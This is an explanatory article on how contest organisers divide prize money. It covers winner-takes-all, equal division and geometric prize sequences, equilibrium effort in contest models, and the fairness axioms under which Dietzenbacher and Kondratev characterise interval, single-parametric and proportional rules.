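# How to divide prize money in contests: winner-takes-all, equal division and geometric prizes

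## Contests, prize sequences and equilibrium

In economics, a contest is a competition in which people spend effort they cannot recover and are rewarded according to their relative performance. Examples include golf and poker tournaments, sales competitions, promotion races inside firms and crowdsourced design challenges. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) gives the older example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held to find the best locomotive design. A steam engine called Rocket won, but the builders of the other engines had also spent time and money they could not recover.

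The organiser of a contest chooses a budget V and a prize sequence, which is a list of prizes v1 ≥ v2 ≥ ... ≥ vn adding up to V, one for each of the n finishing ranks. The organiser announces both beforehand, and the contestants then choose how hard to try. A lower rank never receives a larger prize, since otherwise a contestant could gain by finishing lower on purpose.

There are two quite different ways to choose a prize sequence. One is to ask which divisions are fair, as Dietzenbacher and Kondratev (2020) do in *Fair and Consistent Prize Allocation in Competitions*. The other, much more common among economists, is to ask which division makes contestants work hardest. Economists usually measure this by total effort, the sum of the contestants' expected efforts, though some organisers care more about the single best entry or the number of participants.

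The earliest known treatment is from 1902. Galton's *The most suitable proportion between the values of first and second prizes* considers how an organiser with money for only two prizes should split it. As the statistician Karl Pearson explains in *Life of Francis Galton*, the method requires the average gaps in merit between first, second and third place. For 100 competitors whose merit follows the bell curve, Galton's approximation puts the winner 0.406 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up 0.210 ahead of third. If each prize is proportional to its winner's lead over third place, the best competitor who wins nothing, the ratio is 0.616 to 0.210. First place then gets 74.6 per cent of the money and second gets 25.4 per cent, or about three to one. Pearson's more exact calculation gives the winner 73.6 per cent, so the approximation makes little difference. The number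 of competitors also has little effect, as the winner's share is 71.9 per cent with ten competitors and 74.1 per cent with a thousand.

Galton took everyone's performance as given. His three-to-one ratio rewards people for how far ahead they were, but does not address whether another split would have made them perform better. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev attribute the ratio's later neglect to this weak economic motivation. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981) instead modelled how prizes affect effort. A firm attaches a wage to each rank, workers choose how hard to work knowing those wages, and output depends on effort and luck. With two workers, effort depends on the difference between the winner's and loser's wages, so adding the same sum to both does not change it. Most of the later literature on prizes starts from a version of this model.

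### The prize sequences

The two extremes are winner-takes-all, which gives the whole budget V to the top-ranked contestant, and equal division, which gives each of the n contestants V/n regardless of rank.

In a geometric prize sequence, each rank gets a fixed fraction λ of the prize one rank above, so the prizes are v1, λv1, λ²v1 and so on. The n prizes add up to the budget V, so the first prize is v1 = V(1 − λ)/(1 − λⁿ) for any λ below 1. Setting λ = 0 gives winner-takes-all and λ = 1 gives equal division, so the organiser can move between these extremes by changing λ alone.

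In an arithmetic sequence, the prize gap, which is the difference between the prizes of two adjacent ranks, is constant. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, point out that firms may set bonuses and pay rises as equal steps between ranks (arithmetic prizes) or as equal percentages (geometric prizes).

In a quadratic sequence, the gaps between consecutive prizes shrink by the same amount at each step down the ranking (gaps of 30, 20 and 10, for example), whereas in a geometric sequence they shrink by the same proportion. Quadratic prizes are rare in practice. They come up here because Xiao (2016), in *Asymmetric all-pay contests with heterogeneous prizes*, proved that the contest has exactly one equilibrium when the prizes are geometric or quadratic.

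Finally, loser-gets-nothing divides the budget equally among all ranks except the last, which gets zero. Some papers call it "punish-the-bottom". It can have very different effects from equal division, despite the similar prizes, because contestants lose their share if they finish last.

With a budget of 100 and four contestants, the sequences other than the quadratic look like this:

| Prize sequence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Gini coefficient |
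|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Geometric, λ = 1/2 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0.38 |
| Arithmetic, gap of 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equal division | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The arithmetic row uses a gap of 10, but other gaps are possible. The steepest arithmetic sequence this budget allows is 50, 33.3, 16.7 and 0.

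### Comparing how unequal two sequences are

Much of the theory concerns how effort changes when prizes become "more unequal". By the standard definition, prizes become more unequal when money moves from lower ranks to higher ones. For example, taking 3.3 from second place, 6.7 from third and 3.3 from fourth in the arithmetic row and giving it all to the winner produces the geometric row, which is therefore more unequal. Economists call a move in the opposite direction, from a higher rank to a lower one, a Pigou–Dalton transfer.

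We can quickly test whether such moves can turn one sequence into another by comparing their running totals, which are the top prize, the sum of the top two, the sum of the top three, and so on. If the budgets are the same and one sequence's running total is at least as large at every step, Kim and colleagues call that sequence more unequal (technically, it majorises the other). Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, make the same comparison by adding up from the bottom of the ranking, and call the more unequal contest "more competitive". By this test, winner-takes-all is the most unequal sequence and equal division the least. If the last prize has to be zero, the least unequal is loser-gets-nothing.

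This test cannot rank some pairs of sequences. The running totals are 40, 70, 90 and 100 for the arithmetic sequence, and 33.3, 66.7, 100 and 100 for loser-gets-nothing. The arithmetic totals are higher at the first two ranks and lower at the third, so neither sequence is more unequal than the other by this test.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, can compare any two prize sequences. It is the average absolute difference between two prizes, over all ordered pairs of ranks (including each rank paired with itself), divided by twice the average prize. The coefficient is zero under equal division and (n − 1)/n under winner-takes-all, which is 0.75 with four contestants. Moving money up the ranks always raises it. But it reduces a whole sequence to one number, so the arithmetic and loser-gets-nothing rows both have a coefficient of 0.25, even though the choice between them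 matters to an organiser. Theorems about effort therefore mostly use the running totals.

### Three models of a contest

In all the models, a contestant's payoff is the prize they win minus the cost of their effort, and the same effort costs a more able contestant less. Unless stated otherwise, contestants care only about their average payoff, not its riskiness. The models differ in what contestants know about each other and in whether luck affects the ranking.

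In the all-pay contest with known abilities, the highest effort (or "score") wins for certain, the second highest takes the second prize, and so on. Everyone bears the cost of their own effort, win or lose. The name comes from the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the object. Contestants know their rivals' abilities but not how much effort those rivals will choose. Abilities may be identical, as in the basic model that Kim and colleagues build on, or different, as in Xiao, where some contestants have a lower cost than others for each extra point of score.

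In the private-ability contest, the highest effort still wins, but contestants no longer know their rivals' abilities. Each knows only their own ability and the probability distribution from which the others' were drawn. A strategy therefore specifies how a contestant would choose effort at each possible ability. Baranski and Goel study a version with a finite number of ability levels. In its symmetric equilibrium, the least able contestants choose efforts between zero and a first threshold, the next group chooses efforts between that threshold and a higher one, and the pattern continues up the ability levels, so an abler contestant always finishes ahead of a less able one. With only one ability level, the model reduces to the all-pay contest between equals. With many closely spaced levels, it approximates the continuous version that Moldovanu and Sela analysed in 2001, where each ability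 corresponds to a single effort.

In Lazear and Rosen's noisy tournament, performance is effort plus luck, y = e + X, where each contestant draws X separately from the same distribution. An example is a contest between salespeople whose customers arrive at random. A little more effort shifts the odds slightly rather than turning a certain loss into a certain win. If equally able people all choose the same effort, luck alone decides who finishes where, as Drugov and Ryvkin stress. A close relative is the ratio-form or Tullock contest, named after economist Gordon Tullock. A contestant's chance of winning the first prize is their own effort raised to a power r, divided by the sum of everyone's efforts, each raised to the power r. With two contestants at efforts 3 and 1, the one who exerts more effort wins 75 per cent of the time if r = 1 and 90 per cent if r = 2. This contest is mathematically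 the same as a noisy tournament in which luck adds to the logarithm of effort and follows one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Each contestant's best choice depends on what the others do, so theorists look for a set of choices in which each is best given the others. For example, Ann and Bob are equally able and compete in a ratio-form contest with r = 1. The winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and each unit of effort costs 1. If Ann chooses effort x and Bob chooses y, Ann's expected payoff is 100x/(x + y) − x.

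Ann's best response to Bob's effort y is the x that maximizes her expected payoff. Calculus gives x = 10√y − y, for y between 0 and 100. If Bob puts in 4, Ann should put in 16. But Bob's best response to 16 is 24, so he would want to change his choice. At 25 each, neither wants to change, because the best response to 25 is 10 × 5 − 25 = 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which everybody plays a best response to everybody else, so nobody gains by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the contestants. Ann and Bob each have an expected payoff of 25 here, and both would do better if they could agree to put in 5 each.

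Choosing 25 for certain is a pure strategy. Now keep Ann and Bob, the costs and the prize of 100, but make it an all-pay contest, so that the higher effort wins for sure and a tie goes to a coin toss. No pair of pure strategies survives:

- If both choose the same effort below 100, either one can add a sliver and turn half a chance of winning into certainty.
- If both choose 100 or more, each loses at least 50 on average and would do better to stay at home.
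- If their efforts differ, the winner is trying harder than necessary and could cut back a little without losing the lead.

Contestants get out of this loop by choosing their efforts at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which a contestant draws an effort. Suppose Bob draws his effort uniformly from 0 to 100. If Ann chooses an effort x in that range, she wins with probability x/100, so her expected prize is x, which equals the cost of her effort. Her expected payoff is therefore zero for any effort from 0 to 100, and negative for any effort above 100. Every effort in that range is a best response, and so is drawing at random among them. If Ann also draws uniformly, neither can gain by changing strategy, so these strategies form the contest's equilibrium.

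Because Ann is indifferent, she has no positive reason to randomise in precisely the right way. On the usual reading, the distribution describes what Bob can reasonably expect of her, and she doesn't need to actually randomise. The equilibrium is similar with more contestants and more prizes. Kim and colleagues recall that in the all-pay contest between equals with a last prize of zero, the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, with efforts ranging from zero up to the level whose cost equals the first prize.

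### Why equal division draws no effort

With equal division, the prize is V/n at every rank. A contestant's payoff is V/n minus the cost of effort, so zero effort is the best choice whatever the rivals do. The only equilibrium is therefore for every contestant to exert zero effort.

The argument applies to all three models. In an all-pay contest, extra effort may lift a contestant from last place to first, but both places pay the same. In a private-ability contest, the same is true for the ablest contestant, because effort is costly even for them. In a noisy tournament, extra effort makes some ranks more likely and others less likely, but the expected prize doesn't change if every rank pays the same. Drugov and Ryvkin write the condition for equilibrium effort e as β1v1 + β2v2 + ... + βnvn = c′(e), where βr is the amount by which a little extra effort raises the chance of finishing in rank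 r, and c′(e) is the cost of that extra effort. The β's sum to zero because the probabilities of all the ranks must add up to one. With equal prizes, the left-hand side is therefore zero, and so is effort.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that contestants care only about money and the cost of effort. These models leave out other reasons to try, such as enjoying the work or wanting to avoid the embarrassment of finishing last.

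The same reasoning applies in part to any sequence with a positive last prize. Baranski and Goel observe that subtracting the last prize from every prize leaves the contestants' choices unchanged, since everyone receives at least that much anyway. An organiser who wants only effort therefore gains nothing from a prize for last place. In the geometric row of the table the last prize is 6.7, so 26.7 of the budget is paid out regardless of effort and the four contestants compete for the remaining 73.3. In the arithmetic row they compete for 60. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) calls a contest with equal prizes "trivial" and points out that a consolation prize reduces effort by making the higher ranks less attractive.

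## Equal division and winner-takes-all as opposing principles of fairness

An organiser who wants only effort has no reason to pay the last-placed contestant, but one who also cares about fairness may do so. Egalitarians think the organiser should treat all competitors alike and so divide the prize money equally, while elitists think the reward belongs to the highest position, so the winner should take all. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev describe the two rules in these terms and then work out which other rules meet certain basic standards of fairness.

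Winner-takes-all also treats people equally in one sense, since the same rule applies to everyone. If four equally able people try equally hard for a prize of 100, each has a one in four chance of winning and so an expected prize of 25, the same amount as under equal division. The egalitarian objects to the outcome, in which one person has 100 and the other three have nothing. The elitist replies that the contest was held to find the best competitor, and that equal division gives that person no more than anyone else.

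Philosophers use the term "stakes fairness" for the fairness of the prizes themselves, as opposed to the rules of play or the contestants' starting positions. The term comes from Lesley Jacobs's book *Pursuing Equal Opportunities* (2004). Jacobs thinks winner-takes-all is rarely fair, and gives the example of a divorce settlement in which one spouse gets everything. Brown (2015), in *Principles of stakes fairness in sport*, replies that people usually choose to enter a sporting competition but can be forced into a divorce, so a judgement about one may not apply to the other. Few people complain about musical chairs, where only one child gets a prize. Equal division also suits some contests, such as the children's party game piñata or the Caucus Race in *Alice in Wonderland*.

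On Brown's account, neither principle is right for competitions in general, because the choice of prizes depends on what a competition is for. If the purpose is to share out sweets or give everyone a good time, equal prizes make sense. Winner-takes-all may suit a poker tournament better, since many entrants want a small chance of a very large return. Professional tennis and snooker have to attract the best players, keep everyone trying in every round and pay weaker professionals enough to stay on the tour, so Brown thinks prizes that increase with each round are appropriate there.

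### The axioms

Dietzenbacher and Kondratev take a more abstract approach. They list properties, called axioms, that a fair rule might have, and prove which rules have them. A rule here specifies the prizes for every budget and every number of contestants, because some axioms compare different budgets or different groups.

- Anonymity means that prizes depend on finishing positions and not on who finished there. As Brown explains, the World Boxing Council normally gives the champion 70 per cent of the purse and the challenger 30 per cent, whoever wins the fight. That rule violates anonymity.
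- Order preservation means that a higher rank never gets a smaller prize. Prizes of 40, 40 and 20 satisfy this axiom, but prizes of 40, 45 and 15 do not.
- Endowment monotonicity means that no rank's prize falls when the budget (the "endowment") rises. Suppose an organiser with three contestants divides budgets of up to 90 equally but gives any larger budget to the winner. Raising the budget from 90 to 100 would then cost second and third place 30 each.
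- Consistency means that if any group of contestants pools its prizes and applies the same rule to itself, nobody's prize changes.
- Scale invariance means that each rank's share of the budget is the same for every budget. If a budget of 100 gives prizes of 50, 30 and 20, a budget of 200 must give 100, 60 and 40.

Consistency is the most demanding of these. With λ = 1/2 and a budget of 100, the geometric prizes for four contestants are 53.3, 26.7, 13.3 and 6.7. If first and second place pool their prizes, they have 80, which the rule for two contestants splits two to one, so they get 53.3 and 26.7 again. But if first and third place pool their prizes, they have 66.7, which the rule splits into 44.4 and 22.2. The winner loses 8.9 to third place, so the geometric rule isn't consistent. Loser-gets-nothing isn't consistent either, because any two of the top three hold 66.7 between them, and the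 rule for two contestants would give all of it to the higher-ranked one.

Under both equal division and winner-takes-all, if a group of contestants pools its prizes and divides them again by the same rule, each member's prize stays the same. Under equal division, any group of k contestants pools k equal prizes and divides them equally again. Under winner-takes-all, a group that includes the winner gives the whole budget back to the winner, and any other group has nothing to divide.

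Order preservation and endowment monotonicity are fairly weak because they allow ties. Equal division satisfies order preservation even though it ignores the ranking, and winner-takes-all satisfies endowment monotonicity even though the losers get nothing from a larger budget. Strict order preservation rules out equal division by requiring a higher-ranked contestant to get more, and strict endowment monotonicity rules out winner-takes-all by requiring every prize to rise when the budget rises.

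### Why only the extremes are consistent and scale invariant

Equal division and winner-takes-all satisfy all five axioms, and no other rule does. The proof takes only a few lines.

Start with the rule for two contestants. By scale invariance, the lower-ranked contestant gets some fixed fraction λ of the higher-ranked contestant's prize, whatever the budget. Now take three contestants with prizes v1, v2 and v3. By consistency, any two of them must divide their combined prizes as the rule for two contestants would:

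- Comparing first and second place gives v2 = λv1.
- Comparing second and third place gives v3 = λv2, so v3 = λ²v1.
- Comparing first and third place directly gives v3 = λv1.

The last two results can both hold only if λ² = λ, so λ must be 0 or 1. With λ = 1/2, for example, third place would have to get both a quarter and a half of the first prize. If λ = 1, all contestants get the same prize, which is equal division. If λ = 0, everyone below first place gets nothing, which is winner-takes-all.

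The argument also uses anonymity, since λ has to be the same for every pair. Order preservation is necessary too, because without it an organiser could give the whole budget to the last-placed contestant, which is just as consistent and scale invariant as giving it to the winner. Endowment monotonicity is not needed as a separate assumption, because every scale-invariant rule satisfies it.

### Interval rules

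If the shares can vary with the budget, there are more possibilities. Imagine that an organiser hands out the budget one dollar at a time and never takes a dollar back. Under winner-takes-all, every dollar goes to the winner. An organiser who wants to stay close to equal division gives one dollar to each contestant in order of rank, then starts again from the top. Other rules combine these two patterns. For example, with three contestants:

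| Budget | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Latest dollar goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1st |
| $2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2nd |
| $3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3rd |
| $4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1st |
| $5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1st |
| $6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2nd |
| $7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2nd |
| $8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3rd |
| $9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3rd |
| $10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1st |
| $11 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1st |

Here the organiser first brings each contestant up to $1, in order of rank, and then brings each up to $3. Everything after that goes to the winner. The rule is consistent. With a budget of $6, for instance, first place gets $3 and third place gets $1. If those two divided their combined $4 by the same rule, each would first get $1 and the higher-ranked one would get the other $2, so they would again have $3 and $1.

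This is an example of an interval rule. The organiser chooses ranges of prize money that don't overlap, in this case $0 to $1, $1 to $3, and $3 upwards. If the average prize V/n falls within a range, everyone first gets the amount at the bottom of that range. The remaining money then raises the winner to the top of the range, then the runner-up, and so on until it runs out. If the average prize is outside all the ranges, everyone gets the same. Winner-takes-all has a single range from zero to infinity, and equal division has no ranges.

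Dietzenbacher and Kondratev prove (Theorem 1) that the interval rules are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, order preservation, endowment monotonicity and consistency. This follows from a more general version of the argument about λ. Let g(x) be the prize of the lower-ranked of two contestants when the higher-ranked one gets x. With three contestants, third place must get g(v1) when compared with first place and g(g(v1)) when compared with second, so g(g(x)) = g(x). If g(x) = λx, this becomes λ² = λ again.

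But other functions also satisfy the equation. Suppose the only range is $10 to $30, and the winner gets $20. The runner-up then gets $10. Third place gets $10 when compared with the winner, and also $10 when compared with the runner-up, because two contestants at the bottom of the range get the same. (The full proof has to treat the top of a range separately. While the winner stays at $30, the runner-up can be anywhere from $10 to $30, depending on the budget.)

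Interval rules produce prize lists very different from most real ones. At any given budget, each contestant receives the bottom of a range, the top of it, or, for at most one person, an amount in between, so there are never more than three different prizes. A golf tournament that pays forty finishers forty different amounts therefore can't be using an interval rule. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev accept that consistency may be too strong, and study weaker versions that apply only to groups at neighbouring ranks or at the top of the ranking.

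### Which rules survive stricter requirements

Dietzenbacher and Kondratev then narrow the family of interval rules by adding one requirement at a time, in four corollaries:

| Added requirement | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| First prize is larger than second prize at every budget above zero | Winner-takes-all |
| Every prize rises whenever the budget rises | Equal division |
| The winner's prize rises whenever the budget rises | Winner-takes-surplus rules |
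| Each rank's share is the same at every budget | Equal division and winner-takes-all |

In the first case, the winner and runner-up tie whenever both have reached the top of a range, and everyone ties outside the ranges. The only way to avoid ties for first place at every budget is to have one range that starts at zero and never ends, which is winner-takes-all. The losers then all get zero, so it is impossible to separate all the ranks at every budget if there are three or more contestants.

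The second case follows because within a range only one contestant's prize rises at a time. A strong form of solidarity, in which every prize must rise whenever the budget does, therefore rules out ranges. Together with the other axioms, it leaves only equal division.

The third case leads to the winner-takes-surplus rules. Once the winner has reached the top of a range, their prize stays the same while the others catch up. To avoid this, the organiser must use a single range with no upper limit. Everyone then gets an equal prize up to a fixed sum, and the winner gets all the money above that. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev illustrate the rule with bonuses in a laboratory. Suppose there are five researchers and the fixed sum is $1,000. With a budget of $4,000, each researcher gets $800. With $8,000, four of them get $1,000 and the top-ranked researcher gets $4,000. If the fixed sum is zero,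 the rule becomes winner-takes-all, and if it's larger than any budget could allow, the rule becomes equal division.

Winner-takes-surplus is probably the most practical compromise among the interval rules. It gives everyone something while rewarding the top rank, and it can suit contestants who care about status. It isn't scale invariant, since doubling the laboratory's budget to $16,000 would raise the top bonus to $12,000 and leave the others at $1,000. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the fixed sum is for. If it is meant to cover travel and living costs, as it partly is for Brown's lower-ranked tennis and snooker players, there's no obvious reason for it to double when a sponsor doubles the budget. If it is meant to recognise performance, keeping the shares constant seems more reasonable.

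### Do breakaway groups justify consistency?

Most of these results depend on consistency, so it matters whether an organiser has a good reason to accept it. One of Dietzenbacher and Kondratev's arguments is that a consistent rule gives contestants who break away as a group no reason to reopen the division. If they leave with their prizes and divide them again by the same rule, each gets what they already had.

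This isn't very convincing on its own, because a group that pools its prizes still has the same amount of money to divide. In the geometric example, third place would gain 8.9 from pooling with the winner, but the winner would lose 8.9 and refuse. No inconsistent rule can make everyone in such a group better off.

The argument is stronger when groups have budgets of their own. In *Solidarity to achieve stability*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and colleagues (2023) analyse a model in which every possible group has a budget to share, and each person prefers the group that would pay them most. An arrangement is stable if there is no group whose members would all be strictly better off forming it.

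For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cara rank in that order and every group uses geometric prizes with λ = 1/2. Each of them has nothing alone, and the other groups would pay:

| Group | Budget | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cara | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Ann and Bob | 15 | 10 | 5 | – |
| Ann and Cara | 12 | 8 | – | 4 |
| Bob and Cara | 9 | – | 6 | 3 |

Ann and Bob do better by leaving the group of three. But Bob would then rather be with Cara, who is otherwise alone and gets nothing. Once Bob and Cara are together, Cara would rather join Ann, and Ann would accept. Ann would then rather go back to Bob, so no arrangement is stable. With equal division, Ann and Bob would each get 7.5 together, more than either could get in any other group, so they would stay together. With winner-takes-all they would also stay together, but for a less appealing reason. Bob gets nothing with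 Ann and would like to leave with Cara, but Cara would get nothing with Bob either, so she has no reason to join him.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues prove that a rule prevents both such cycles and cases where two members of the same groups rank those groups in opposite ways, for every possible set of budgets, exactly when it satisfies an axiom they call solidarity. Solidarity requires that when new people join a group, whether or not its budget changes, no existing member gains while another loses. They also show that solidarity is equivalent to endowment monotonicity and consistency together. When people are ranked and order preservation holds, only the interval rules qualify.

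So consistency helps to prevent breakaways, but it isn't always necessary. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues give an example in which every pair shares equally, while the group of three gives one member priority. The pairs have budgets of 10, 8 and 6, and the group of three divides its budget of 15 into 6, 4.5 and 4.5. This rule isn't consistent, because the first two members get 10.5 in total, which they would have to share equally as a pair. Yet the group of three is stable, because at least one member of every pair would lose by leaving.

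The model also assumes that people know the ranking before they form groups, perhaps from expertise or past performance. This setup might describe clubs deciding whether to leave a league, but not most races or design competitions, where the organiser owns the budget and the runner-up can't leave with a share of it.

Bargaining over league revenue depends on more than fairness. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2026) explain in *The economics of sportscast revenue sharing* that North American leagues tend to share national broadcasting revenue equally because almost all the clubs have to approve the contract. European leagues more often pay for performance because they compete with each other for talent. The shares differ a lot even within Europe. Barcelona and Real Madrid each used to get more than 20 per cent of the Spanish league's revenue, while the two highest earners in England together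 got only 13 per cent of their league's.

Economists also disagree about whether consistency is a principle of fairness. Thomson (2012), in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, notes that some authors describe it that way and others call it an "operational principle". On the operational view, consistency is mostly of practical value, because an organiser could pay some of the contestants first, apply the rule to the money left for the others, and end up with the same prizes. This convenience is a weak reason to reject a graduated prize list that contestants otherwise consider fair.

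### Is it fair to reward rank?

Order preservation seems to be the least controversial axiom, but its main justification may be incentives. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev defend it by arguing that a contestant shouldn't be able to gain by finishing lower. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero similarly report a consensus that revenue allocation in sport should reward performance for the sake of incentives, though they add that competitions don't always do this.

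Order preservation is harder to defend as a principle of fairness. One of Brown's ten principles allows a competition to give the last-placed competitor more than their performance would justify, for instance in a society with a special reason to honour glorious failure. If the organiser unexpectedly decided after the contest to pay last place more than the rank above, no competitor would have had a reason to lose on purpose. Someone who still thinks the prize unfair needs a different argument, for example that better performance deserves more.

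If prizes are meant to reward performance, rank is a crude measure. Brown imagines a knockout tournament in which eight players compete for $5 million. The winner gets $2 million, the runner-up $1 million, the losing semi-finalists $500,000 each and the losing quarter-finalists $250,000 each. This can seem unfair if the winner wasn't twice as good as the runner-up. Brown's alternative is to make prizes proportional to performance, which resembles Galton's idea of paying people according to their lead over third place. The organiser can then announce the formula in advance, but not the exact prizes. Brown also recognises an elitist argument that winning is special regardless of the margin, which could justify a larger first prize than performance alone would.

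Luck makes it harder to defend prizes for rank as a reward for merit. In a noisy tournament between equally able people who choose the same effort, the winner has done nothing that the others haven't. An organiser who promised the winner a prize still owes it to them, but because of the promise, not because they deserved it more. The promise also doesn't settle which prizes the organiser should have offered. Poker players may prefer a big prize that depends partly on luck, while people who compete for a living may not.

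Talent and training raise a similar problem, since contestants don't choose the abilities they are born with and some are much better trained than others. Brown considers the argument that giving losers something can partly make up for unequal opportunities, hidden unfairness in the procedure and mistakes by judges. But if the competition were perfectly fair in those respects, this argument would give no reason to pay the losers. An egalitarian who thinks natural talent also shouldn't determine income would still have a reason.

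If a contest is meant to identify the best competitor, it makes sense to give that person the title even if they were lucky to be born with their ability. The elitist therefore doesn't have to claim that winners deserve their talent. But this doesn't settle who should get the money. Brown suggests that winner-takes-all suits honours and valuable opportunities, such as the right to fight for a championship, better than it suits prize money. A competition can follow the elitist principle for its title and still divide its prize money more equally.

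Neither principle takes account of who brought in the money. In boxing, the champion usually attracts more of the revenue than the challenger. At the World Boxing Council's convention in 2010, the boxers involved, the promoter Don King and others agreed that Vitali Klitschko, then the council's heavyweight champion, would get 70 per cent of the purse when he fought the winner of a final eliminator, because of his greater marketing value. This split violates anonymity, but it isn't obviously unfair, since the contestants contributed different amounts to the budget. Anonymity is easier to accept when the money comes from a sponsor or equal entry fees, though Brown points out that equal entry fees can exclude people who can't afford them.

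Some libertarians would say that any division is fair if the contestants freely agreed to it. Brown replies that boxing fans often criticise the division of a purse even though they know both boxers signed the contract. Consent may explain why an organiser can pay the announced prizes without wronging anyone, but people can still ask whether a different prize sequence would have been fairer.

The axioms concern only how to divide a fixed budget once the ranking is final, and none of them refers to effort. Equal division and winner-takes-all therefore do equally well on all five, even though self-interested contestants have no reason to try under equal division. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev leave for future research which of their rules would draw the most effort.

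## Geometric prizes as a compromise between the two principles

Geometric prizes are consistent for groups with consecutive ranks, but not for groups that skip a rank. With prizes of $4, $2 and $1 (λ = 1/2), dividing first and second place's combined $6 by the same rule gives them $4 and $2 again. Dividing first and third place's combined $5 gives them $3.33 and $1.67 instead of $4 and $1.

Dietzenbacher and Kondratev therefore also study local consistency, which requires consistency only for groups with consecutive ranks. One argument for this restriction is that when first and third place divide their money as a pair, the rule treats third place as the runner-up and ignores the person who finished between them. Consecutive groups are also fairly natural, such as the last few players in a poker tournament or the lower division of a league.

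Some obvious compromises fail even local consistency, the weaker requirement that the way two contestants with adjacent ranks split a given sum can't depend on how many others entered. One such rule divides half the budget equally and gives the other half to the winner. With $12 and three contestants, the prizes are $8, $2 and $2. But if the top two pool their $10 and divide it again by the same rule, they get $7.50 and $2.50. The winner gets three times as much as the runner-up when there are two contestants, four times as much when there are three, and eleven times as much when there are ten.

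### Single-parametric rules

Let f(x) be the runner-up's prize in a two-person contest when the winner gets x. Local consistency means that, in a larger contest, the same function must determine each prize from the one above it. If first place gets x, second gets f(x), third gets f(f(x)), and so on. Dietzenbacher and Kondratev call such rules single-parametric, because the first prize determines all the others.

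Their Theorem 2 shows that these are the rules that satisfy local consistency, anonymity, order preservation and endowment monotonicity, provided the winner's prize rises whenever the budget does. Without that condition, the runner-up's prize could change while the winner's stayed the same, as happens under some interval rules, so f(x) would not be a single number.

The function f must be continuous, never fall as x rises, and never exceed x. The organiser sets the first prize x so that x + f(x) + f(f(x)) + ... equals the budget. Only one value of x satisfies this, because the sum rises with x.

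Equal division has f(x) = x and winner-takes-all has f(x) = 0. Another possibility is a fixed prize gap of $10, with f(x) = x − 10 (or zero, if x is below 10). Four contestants then divide $100 into $40, $30, $20 and $10, and divide $200 into $65, $55, $45 and $35. This might suit an organiser who thinks each step up the ranking is worth a fixed sum. But the winner's share falls from 40 to 32.5 per cent when the budget doubles, so the rule isn't scale invariant.

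### Why scale invariance requires a constant ratio

As before, scale invariance gives the runner-up in a two-person contest a fixed fraction λ of the winner's prize, so f(x) = λx. Applying f repeatedly gives prizes of x, λx, λ²x and so on. This is Dietzenbacher and Kondratev's Corollary 6, which shows that adding scale invariance reduces the single-parametric rules to the geometric ones. Local consistency sets no direct condition on first and third place as a pair, so λ² need not equal λ.

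The share of the budget that goes to rank r is λʳ⁻¹(1 − λ)/(1 − λⁿ), or 1/n if λ = 1. In the example above, the winner's share is (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7, or $4 out of $7. For any λ strictly between 0 and 1, each rank gets more than the rank below and every prize rises with the budget, a combination that no fully consistent rule achieves.

The number of contestants matters less to the winner than one might expect:

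| Winner's share | 5 contestants | 10 contestants | 50 contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 51.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| λ = 0.7 | 36.1% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| λ = 0.9 | 24.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% |

In a large contest, the winner gets about 1 − λ of the budget however many people enter, but low ranks can get almost nothing. With λ = 0.7 and a budget of $1 million, fiftieth place gets less than one cent.

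### Top consistency and proportional rules

Dietzenbacher and Kondratev also consider top consistency, which applies only to groups made up of the first k ranks. It fits poker tournaments naturally, since players are eliminated from the bottom of the ranking upwards. Once the organiser has paid the eliminated players, the remaining prizes should be those the rule would give in a new contest between the remaining players for the remaining money.

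Theorem 3 describes the rules that satisfy this weaker requirement, which are called parametric rules. If the winner's prize x rises with the budget, each lower prize is a function of x, so the prizes are x, f₂(x), f₃(x) and so on. If the rule is also scale invariant, each lower prize is a fixed fraction of x (Corollary 8). The result is a proportional rule, in which the organiser fixes a weight for each rank and pays prizes in proportion to the weights.

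For example, weights of 3, 1 and 1 divide $5 into $3, $1 and $1. If the top two pool their $4, they get $3 and $1 again. But second and third place would have to split their $2 into $1.50 and $0.50, so the rule isn't locally consistent. To prevent this, each weight must have the same ratio to the next, which makes the weights geometric.

Proportional rules give the organiser much more freedom than geometric ones. With ten prizes, the organiser can choose nine ratios under a proportional rule but only one under a geometric rule. Neither family prevents the breakaways described in the previous section, and Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues give an example with the weights 3, 1 and 1.

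### Comparison with real prize tables

Dietzenbacher and Kondratev find that the prizes at the final of the 2019 World Championship of Online Poker (WCOOP) fit a geometric sequence with λ = 0.713. Each prize is then about half the prize two ranks above. With nine players at the table, this λ would give the winner 30.1 per cent of the money and ninth place 2.0 per cent.

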